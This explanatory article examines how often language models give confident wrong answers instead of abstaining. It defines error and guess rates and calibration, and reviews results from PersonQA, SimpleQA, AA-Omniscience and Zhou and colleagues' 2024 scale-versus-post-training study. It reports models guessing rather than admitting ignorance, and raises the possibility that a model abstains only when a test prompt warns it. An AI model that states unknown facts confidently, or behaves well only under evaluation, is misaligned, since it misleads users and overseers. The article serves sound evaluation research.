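# Confident errors across language model generations: the roles of scale and post-training

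## What is a confident error, and how is it counted?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When asked a factual question it has not learned to answer, it may decline, or it may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Such a wrong answer is a confident error. It tends to do more harm than a refusal because the reader sees no sign in the text that it needs checking.

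Some newer models decline less often than older ones. Whether they also make more confident errors depends partly on what one counts.

### How a language model is made

Training has two phases. In the first, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, usually billions of them) until it predicts the next token well. A token is a word or part of a word. "Scale" means the number of parameters and the amount of text and computation used in this phase. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters and were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

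Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with an assistant on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute built from that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. These two models are a matched pair, meaning a base model and an assistant built from it.

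Post-training covers every step that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, still by predicting the next token.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often comes next. People compare responses, developers train a separate "reward model" to predict which response people will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model, because it trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

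Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check. For example, a solution to a mathematics problem earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method under that name and applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

The phases overlap more than these definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a late stage of base-model training to prepare the model for post-training. A "base" model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

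The amount of post-training varies between models and is not always small. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, pretraining and its late stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Lambert puts post-training at about 5% of the computation behind DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, and says that share is growing quickly at the leading laboratories.

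### Three outcomes and two rates

Ordinary test scores divide responses into right and wrong, which hides the difference between a refusal and a false statement. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies each response as correct, avoidant or incorrect. The shares of all questions in these classes are c, a and i, respectively, and they add up to 1.

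The error rate is i, the share of all questions answered wrongly. The guess rate is i/(a + i), the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Zhou and colleagues call the guess rate "ultracrepidarianism", an old word for offering opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge.

Suppose three models each face the same 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong | Error rate | Guess rate | Wrong share of answers given |
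|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| B | 70 | 3 | 27 | 27% | 90% | 28% |
| C | 85 | 1 | 14 | 14% | 93% | 14% |

If B replaces A, confident errors rise on both rates. If C replaces A, they fall on the error rate, from 20% to 14%, but rise on the guess rate, which nearly triples. C makes fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly, but when it lacks the correct answer, it almost always gives an answer anyway.

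The last column gives the chance that a model is wrong when it answers. A is the worst of the three on this measure, B is the worst on the error rate, and C is the worst on the guess rate.

A small piece of algebra shows why the two rates part company. The error rate equals the share of questions not answered correctly multiplied by the guess rate:

i = (1 − c) × i/(a + i)

For model A that is 0.60 × 0.333 = 0.20, and for model C it is 0.15 × 0.933 = 0.14. Later models in a line can guess on a larger share of the questions outside their knowledge and still make fewer errors, as long as that knowledge grows fast enough.

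Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI's contractors wrote to be hard for the models of the day. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 8.6%. Haiku, however, got 19.6% wrong and left 75.3% unattempted, while GPT-4o mini got 90.5% wrong and left 0.9% unattempted. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Haiku therefore gave a wrong answer to about 21%, which is its guess rate. GPT-4o mini's guess rate was about 99%.

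Which rate matters more depends on the use. Someone who will act on every answer cares about the total number of errors, while someone asking whether a model abstains on questions it can't answer correctly will look at the guess rate. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, model B beats model A by 43 to 20, but model A scores higher if the penalty is set above about 4.3 points.

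The guess rate also has weaknesses. It treats every question the model failed to answer correctly as one it did not know, and every lucky guess as knowledge. It also compares models on different questions, and the 15 that model C failed to answer correctly are probably harder or more obscure than the 60 for model A. C's guess rate might be higher partly because some of its questions look easy but are not.

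Benchmarks also define the classes differently. On AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test from the firm Artificial Analysis, a grading model can also mark an answer partly correct, for instance "25" where the right figure is 24.8. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines a "hallucination rate" of i/(p + i + a), where p is the share of partly correct answers. This is the guess rate with p added to the denominator, which can matter when most answers are correct. If a stricter grader moved five of model C's 85 correct answers into the partly correct class, C's rate would drop from 93% to 70% with no change in its wrong answers.

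Avoidance is the most loosely defined class. Zhou and colleagues include explicit refusals, whether for lack of knowledge or on ethical grounds, and also text that does not answer the question, such as a base model's rambling. A fall in the avoidance share a from a base model to an assistant may therefore reflect fewer admissions of ignorance or just less gibberish, and a does not distinguish between the two.

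Hedged answers cause a similar problem. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and a response that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect. On AA-Omniscience, a response counts as not attempted if it starts with an admission of not knowing who devised a certain thought experiment and then suggests two philosophers who might have.

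The instructions also matter. Jackson and colleagues told each model before it answered that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave no such standing instruction and used everyday phrasings of each question. A wrong answer seems like stronger evidence of a disposition to guess when the model has been invited to abstain, so rates from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

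### Three meanings of confidence

So far "confident" has meant only that the model did not abstain, but other studies use the word differently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three signals and warn against treating them as interchangeable.

One measure of confidence is the probability of the generated words. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it produced gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.90 and 0.97 has a product of 0.86 and a geometric mean of about 0.95. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang,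 Li and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a high-confidence error when this mean is at least 0.95, so the example would just qualify if it were wrong.

Word probability is a somewhat indirect guide to confidence in a fact, because it also reflects phrasing. A model might split its probability between "Bush" and "George W. Bush" even if it gives almost no probability to any other person. Wei and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking each question 100 times and recording how often the most common answer appeared.

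Stated confidence is what the model writes, typically a percentage, when someone asks how sure it is. It is easy to get from any chatbot, including those whose makers do not publish word probabilities, but it changes with the wording of the request.

The remaining signal is whether the answer is hedged. Readers take "The capital is X" as a firm claim, but not "I think it may be X, but please check." Most users have only this signal, since they never see token probabilities and rarely ask for a percentage.

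These signals can disagree. A model may assign an answer a probability of 0.4 and still state it without hedging. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on three benchmarks while raising the penalty for wrong answers. The quality of the models' stated confidence held steady as the penalty rose, so it could still have helped them decide which answers to withhold, but they failed to abstain. A result about one kind of confidence is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a rise in high-probability errors does not by itself show that a model declines to answer less often.

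### Calibration

Confidence is a problem only when it doesn't match performance. A model is well calibrated when the two match, so if it gives a large number of answers 75% confidence, about 75% of them are right. Calibration is different from accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on days when it rains 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated but still can't say which of those days will be wet.

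The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ the fraction of them that are right, and confₘ their average confidence.

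Suppose 100 answers are split into two bins by confidence. The lower bin has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 28 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The upper bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.15. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13.

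The model in this example is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but the formula uses only the size of each gap. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With the same 100 answers in a single bin, average confidence is 0.81, accuracy is 0.76, and the ECE falls to 0.05.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are useless for catching errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model that always reports its own overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the example, such a model would report 76% confidence in every answer, so its scores would not distinguish the 24 wrong answers from the rest. Some studies therefore also report AUROC, which measures how often a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. This model's AUROC would be no better than chance.

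ECE also excludes abstentions, since they give no answer to assess. A model that answered every question and gave an accurate percentage confidence for each answer would have excellent calibration and a guess rate of 100%. Whether its wrong answers count as "confident errors" depends on whether the reader sees the percentages.

### Two changes that usually arrive together

A new model generation tends to combine a larger base model, or more pretraining text, with a new post-training recipe. Zhou and colleagues call these changes "scaling up" and "shaping up". The public sees only the combined result, so if the newer model declines less and guesses more, it is hard to tell which of the two changed its errors.

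The two factors given earlier do not necessarily separate the effects of scale and post-training. Scale may affect more than c, which depends on what a model knows, and post-training may affect more than the guess rate, which depends on what the model does when it does not know. A larger base model might produce plausible wrong answers instead of rambling, even before post-training. Post-training can also change test scores substantially by itself. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute raised a small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 with a new post-training recipe, leaving most of the pretraining as it was.

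## Have confident errors risen from one generation to the next?

Some newer models make more confident errors than the ones they replaced, and some make fewer. The error rate and the guess rate often move in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues found that, among models released between 2020 and 2023, newer ones avoided answering less often. Results since then are more mixed.

### OpenAI's o-series

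OpenAI's own tests show a clear rise in confident errors in its o-series, a line of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document for that release, compares the two new models with the older o1 on tests including PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA.

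OpenAI reported an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each model. The card doesn't state what the hallucination rate is a share of, but the two figures never add up to more than 100%, so both are probably shares of all questions. If so, the remainder is roughly the share of questions the model declined to answer, and the guess rate can be calculated from these figures.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong (error rate) | Remainder | Guess rate |
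|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones. For every 100 questions, it attempted 29 more than o1, which resulted in 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 had kept o1's guess rate of 30%, its error rate would have fallen to about 12%.

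A better model is left with harder questions, but that can explain only a little of this jump. Suppose o3 correctly answered every question that o1 did, and its 12 extra correct answers were all to questions o1 had left unanswered. Of the 41 questions that o3 did not answer correctly, o1 would then have answered 16 wrongly, a guess rate of 39%. On the same questions, o3's rate was 80%.

OpenAI expected the poor result for o4-mini because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The figures fit that explanation. Although o4-mini had a slightly lower guess rate than o3, it made more errors because it failed to answer 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for o3. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", some accurate and some not, but did not explain why and called for more research. Later explanations have pointed to how reasoning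 models are rewarded in training.

From o1 to o3, the error rate on SimpleQA rose from 44% to 51%, compared with a dramatic rise on PersonQA. OpenAI called the SimpleQA effect minor, but o1 was already guessing on 83% of the SimpleQA questions it couldn't answer correctly, so there was little room for a large rise.

### A test that invites models to abstain

AA-Omniscience is better suited to comparing models over time, because one firm runs it on releases from many companies and tells each model to answer only if it is confident. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering and other professional fields. Jackson and colleagues built an automated agent that writes questions from authoritative publications, discards ambiguous ones and tests the rest on models from several laboratories to check that they are hard enough. They wanted questions whose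 answers only an expert in the field would know.

Models get no documents or search tools, so they must answer from what they learned in training. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot with web search would be wrong.

In the first results, from November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy of the 36 models, 39%. GPT-5 was run at its "high" setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Grok 4's guess rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so despite their equal accuracy, Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

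The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth.

Jackson and colleagues also compared these scores with the firm's Intelligence Index, an average over ten tests of general ability, and found that general ability didn't reliably predict a low guess rate. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general tests but badly on this one because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, did well on this test despite trailing the leading models on most general tests. The researchers judge it a safer source of facts than the newer Kimi K2 Thinking or Grok 4 Fast.

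Claude 4.5 Haiku shows that a model can know relatively little and still often refrain from guessing. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its guess rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, compared with about 31% for the much more knowledgeable Claude 4.1 Opus. However, more than half of the answers Haiku gave were wrong.

### The record by company

Later reports often give accuracy and the index but not the guess rate, which can be calculated from them. When GPT-5.5 was new, for example, its accuracy was 57% and its index was 20. It therefore gave wrong answers to 57 − 20 = 37% of all questions, and since it did not answer 43% correctly, its guess rate was 37/43, or about 86%. In the table, "≈" marks figures calculated this way or from one of the other published numbers. These figures can be a few points off because the inputs are rounded.

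| Company | Model (effort setting) | Results from | Test version | Correct | Guess rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 1 | 39% | 81% | ≈49% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 1 | 57% | ≈86% | ≈37% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Sept 2026 | 1 | – | 92% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sept 2026 | 1 | – | 51% | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Nov 2026 | 1.1 | – | 59% | – |
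| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 1 | 54% | 88% | ≈40% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 1 | – | ≈50% | – |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Late 2026 | 1.1 | – | 4% | – |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct 2026 | Unclear | – | 11% | – |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Late 2026 | 1.1 | – | 4% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 1 | 36% | ≈49% | ≈31% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 1 | 43% | 58% | ≈33% |
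| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 1 | 61% | ≈62% | ≈24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Oct 2026 | Unclear | – | 50% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Autumn 2026 | 1 | 67% | ≈73% | ≈24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Nov 2026 | 1.1 | 79% | ≈57% | ≈12% |

The guess rate of OpenAI's models rose for most of this period and then fell sharply. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard at the time. Its guess rate was about five points higher than GPT-5's, but its error rate was about twelve points lower because it answered many more questions correctly. The guess rate didn't rise steadily, since Jackson and colleagues had placed GPT-5.1 among the models that combined broad knowledge with relatively few guesses.

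The sharp reversal came in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-6 Astra missed slightly fewer questions and guessed on a much smaller share of them, so its error rate must have dropped by more than 40%. The change in accuracy is also too small for a different mix of missed questions to explain much of the fall in the guess rate. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be a partial return to guessing if the two tests were the same.

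The rate has changed most across Google's models. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Gemini 3 Pro a rate of 88%. The article describes this as a share of all answers, but that can't be right, because the model answered 54% of the questions correctly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate fell by 38 percentage points with the next model, about three months later. It then fell to between 4% and 11% with the Gemini 4 models.

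Anthropic's Opus models changed less. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, the guess rate rose by about nine points and the error rate by about two, the only step in the table where both can be seen to rise. Artificial Analysis listed an accuracy of 61% and an index of 37 for Claude Opus 5. By then the error rate had fallen well below its starting level, but the guess rate was still around 60%. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's stronger Fable line, had the highest accuracy on the benchmark in late 2026 and was wrong on only about 12% of the questions, but it still guessed on more than half of those it did not answer correctly.

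The rate for a fourth company, xAI, fell from 64% with Grok 4 to 17% with a version of Grok 4.20 in the first half of 2026. That was the lowest rate on the leaderboard at the time.

A model can have a low guess rate without being a good model. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in autumn 2026, at 1%, but it is a very small model that abstains on nearly everything it can't answer. The Gemini 4 results are more impressive because Gemini 4 Carbon is also among the strongest models on general tests.

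### What changed besides the models

Some of the movement in the table comes from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, as a set of 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, fixed ambiguous questions, and added new ones. The firm warns against comparing scores directly across versions.

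The warning applies more to the error rate than to the guess rate. The guess rate excludes correct answers, so removing questions that a model always got right does not change its guess rate, but it lowers the model's accuracy and raises its error rate. New and repaired questions can change both rates. The rise in guess rate from 51% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra spans the change of version, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's models have started to guess more again. The earlier fall from 92% to 51% happened within version 1.

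The model used to grade the answers also changed. Jackson and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and in August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini grader with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on the overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, but that index averages many tests, so the guess rate could have shifted more. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy is 54% in one report and 56% in another, which gives some idea of how much drift to expect for a single model.

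Effort settings make a difference for some models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon with a guess rate of 4% at medium effort, while the firm's late-October figures gave it 11% at high effort. More reasoning may have made the model more likely to guess, but the October figure dates from around the change of version, so effort may not explain the whole difference. Effort seems to matter little for Claude Fable 5.2, whose accuracy and net score imply guess rates of about 57%, 59% and 57% at its high, xhigh and max settings. The Fable results come from a set-up that included a second, "fallback" model, so they may not describe Fable alone.

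Companies also have more reason to do well on this test now that Artificial Analysis gives a low guess rate 5% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, which companies compete to lead. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical on average, so leaked answers are probably not a problem. But a model could have learned to abstain when a prompt warns it against wrong answers and still guess when a user asks the same question without the warning.

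### Do wrong answers sound unsure?

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models with publicly available parameters indicate, unprompted, that they are guessing. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They told the models to answer accurately and concisely and did not mention abstaining.

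The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might". They hedged on the other 24.7%, compared with 11.1% of correct answers, but the difference was too small to be much use to a reader. As a confidence score, an answer's wording had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance.

The models declined mostly when a question was visibly incomplete, and much less readily when they lacked the knowledge to answer it. On questions with their subject intact, they got 38.5% wrong and abstained on under 2%, a guess rate of about 96%. Most of the abstentions were on multiple-choice questions whose options were missing. When the subject was removed, the models asked for clarification or declined a third of the time, and the guess rate fell to about 51%.

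The study includes one pair of successive generations, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Both declined about a third of the incomplete questions, but the newer model hedged its wrong answers more often. The share of wrong answers without a hedge was 80.9% for Gemma 3 and 60.8% for Gemma 4. Each percentage is based on only about a hundred wrong answers.

The share of unhedged errors depends on how raters classify wording. Sadi and colleagues grouped answers containing "likely" or "generally" with plain statements, though a stricter reader might call those words hedges. Their two raters at first agreed only moderately about hedging, scoring 0.498 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed perfectly after re-reading the definitions and scoring again. The raters had also marked many replies as wrong answers when the replies only asked for the missing information.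 An audit before the final analysis moved 247 of the 1,420 factual replies into the abstention category.

### Why the record can't name a cause

Confident errors have not generally risen from one generation to the next. OpenAI's o3 guessed much more than o1 on PersonQA, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher guess rates than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience. An explanation has to account for both those increases and the large falls at OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2026.

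Any explanation must also account for differences between contemporary models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 on its Intelligence Index. A few weeks earlier, it had reported guess rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Because the two models scored almost the same on general ability, something else must explain the gap in their guess rates.

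Comparing releases also cannot separate scale from post-training, since the two usually change together. For example, GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which may mean that it is a larger model. If so, the larger model guessed less. But prices also reflect demand and profit margins, and OpenAI could have changed its post-training for the same release.

The step from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is more suggestive. The 38-point drop came within three months, and the version number implies a small update, so it looks more like the result of new post-training than of a new base model. This is still an inference from the release dates and the version number.

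The o3 and o4-mini results come closest to varying size within one generation. The smaller model made many more errors on PersonQA but guessed at a similar rate, which would fit the idea that size determines how much a model learns and post-training determines how it responds when it lacks the answer. But the two models may also have differed in training. OpenAI hasn't released their base models, so outsiders can't check how often those models guessed before post-training.

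## What did the 2024 study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models show?

Outsiders can compare some older models before and after post-training, because their developers released both the base model and the assistant built from it. Zhou and colleagues compared nine such pairs in a study of 32 models, which *Nature* published in September 2024. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions than the base models and gave many more wrong answers. Among the base models, larger ones also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. So both scale and post-training seem to have raised the error rate.

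The study is weaker evidence that models became less cautious, because the base models mostly avoided questions by producing text that didn't answer anything, rather than by declining to answer.

The study also covers an early period. The newest of its 32 models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, date from 2023, and none is a reasoning model. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of expert reactions, the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll complained that the journal received the paper in June 2023 and took more than a year to publish it.

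### The models and the questions

The models come from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which an open scientific collaboration called BigScience built.

| Family | Base models | Post-trained models | Kind of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4 GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters | text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of GPT-4 | SFT for 001 and 002, RLHF for the rest, with added safety measures from GPT-3.5-turbo on |
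| LLaMA | 4 LLaMA models and 3 LLaMA-2 models, from 7 to 70 billion | 3 LLaMA-2 chat models | RLHF and safety training |
| BLOOM | 6 models, from 560 million to 176 billion | 6 BLOOMz models | Multitask fine-tuning, a form of SFT on many different tasks |

Zhou and colleagues tested them on five kinds of task, three of which depend more on skill than on remembered facts.

| Task | Items | What the model has to do | What makes an item hard |
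|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another | Obscurity of the city |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
| Transforms | 730 | Edit or reformat a piece of text | Length of the text and how much of it must change |

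The researchers gave the models every item in 15 wordings, which they took or adapted from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. One anagram prompt begins "Unscramble this string of letters", and another is a request to rearrange the letters into a single word. They ran the models without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or user) and at a temperature of zero. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next token, so chance plays almost no part in its response.

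The tests produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand. The team wrote pattern-matching rules to sort them into correct, avoidant and incorrect, which was feasible because the models' responses tend to follow a limited number of patterns. The need to grade automatically also shaped the questions. For example, the locality task leaves out cities with multi-word names, such as Buenos Aires.

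The researchers surveyed people recruited online, most of them without special expertise, about how hard they expected the items to be. To compare difficulty across tasks, they used the answers to convert each task's difficulty measure to a scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail the item. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and naming the largest city within 39 km of Akil scores almost 100. These scores are based on people's expectations, which may not match how often people actually fail.

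### Separating scale from post-training

The matched pairs are the six BLOOM and BLOOMz models and the three sizes of LLaMA-2 with their chat versions. The two models in each pair have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so a difference in their answers should come from post-training. By the study's figures, turning a BLOOM model into a BLOOMz model took only 2% to 3% more computation.

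Zhou and colleagues then plotted the share of avoidant answers, the share of wrong answers and the guess rate against the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The plot covers the 17 base models and 9 post-trained models whose training computation they knew, and shows the two groups separately. A difference between the groups at the same amount of computation suggests an effect of post-training, while a trend within a group as computation increases suggests an effect of scale.

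Post-trained models were much less likely than base models to avoid answering, and they gave many more wrong answers. Among the base models, the share of wrong answers rose considerably with computation. The share of correct answers also rose, so the share of questions they avoided must have fallen by the sum of these two increases.

With more computation, the post-trained models gave more correct answers but no fewer wrong ones. The extra correct answers therefore replaced avoidant responses, and the guess rate rose because avoidance fell while the share of wrong answers did not.

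The GPT family changed the most. Avoidance dropped sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA family showed a smaller but still clear shift between its earliest and latest models.

Post-training also made the models answer more questions correctly and depend less on how a question was phrased. The study's stability score averages the probability that a model which succeeds with one wording also succeeds with another and the probability that a model which fails with one wording also fails with another. Post-trained models scored higher both when success meant answering correctly and when it meant avoiding a wrong answer.

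### Errors on easy questions

Zhou and colleagues found little sign that models avoided hard questions more than easy ones, as they should if avoidance reflected their limits. As difficulty increased, wrong answers, rather than avoidance, mostly replaced correct ones. Avoidance rose with difficulty only in a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, locality and science, and even there the correlation was weak.

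The models also did not become reliable on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, after adjusting for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Its almost perfect performance on the easier science questions was an exception.

The researchers describe this with a measure they call difficulty concordance. A model with perfect concordance would get everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, so a user could learn where to stop trusting the model. For correct answers, the post-trained models had lower concordance than the base models. According to Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted in 2022 that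 the mismatch between human and machine difficulty might shrink over time.

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, has suggested that chatbots should say they don't know when a question's difficulty exceeds a set threshold, according to the technology site Futurism. How hard people find a question predicts errors fairly well, so this rule would probably prevent many wrong answers, but not those on easy questions, where readers are least likely to check.

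### Did the base models show caution?

Zhou and colleagues call a response "prudent" if it is either correct or avoidant, so the share of prudent responses is c + a, or 1 − i. By this definition, every response from a program that printed random letters would be prudent, because it would count as avoidant. The base models did better than that, but most of their avoidant responses were also text that nobody could interpret as an answer.

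A base model has learned to continue documents, where a question may be followed by something other than its answer, such as another question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, make a similar objection to studies of reasoning in base models. They argue that predicting text is a different objective from being correct, so base models shouldn't be judged as if they were trying to give correct answers. The objection seems at least as strong for avoidance, because a model that isn't trying to answer can't be withholding an answer out of caution.

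The study's results on prompt wording support this reading. The largest GPT-3 base model and the LLaMA base models could answer some easy questions only with certain prompts. When a model fails to answer under one wording but answers correctly under another, the first response is poor evidence of what it knows.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters for the guess rate. Suppose a base model and the assistant built from it each get 100 questions, and we split the avoidant responses into admissions of ignorance and irrelevant text.

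| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Irrelevant text | Guess rate | Guess rate without irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 30 | 2 | 48 | 38% | 94% |
| Assistant | 40 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 83% | 86% |

If irrelevant text counts as avoidance, the guess rate more than doubles from the base model to the assistant. If it doesn't, the guess rate falls, and the assistant admits ignorance four times as often as the base model. The assistant gives 20 more wrong answers either way, but whether it has become more likely to guess depends on how the irrelevant text is classified.

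Zhou and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by looking at the types of avoidance. They report that in post-trained models, "epistemic" avoidance, an explanation that the model doesn't know or can't do the task, replaced some of the irrelevant text. They call this a positive trend, but add that it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

That is a good reply if the question is whether users now see more wrong answers. It doesn't show that post-training made models less cautious, and the growth in real admissions of ignorance suggests that it made some models more cautious. The weak link between avoidance and difficulty in the last three GPT models, all post-trained, suggests the same. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) also found that post-training can increase abstention. The smaller instruction-tuned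 versions of Google's Gemma abstained more than their base models, even on questions that had an answer.

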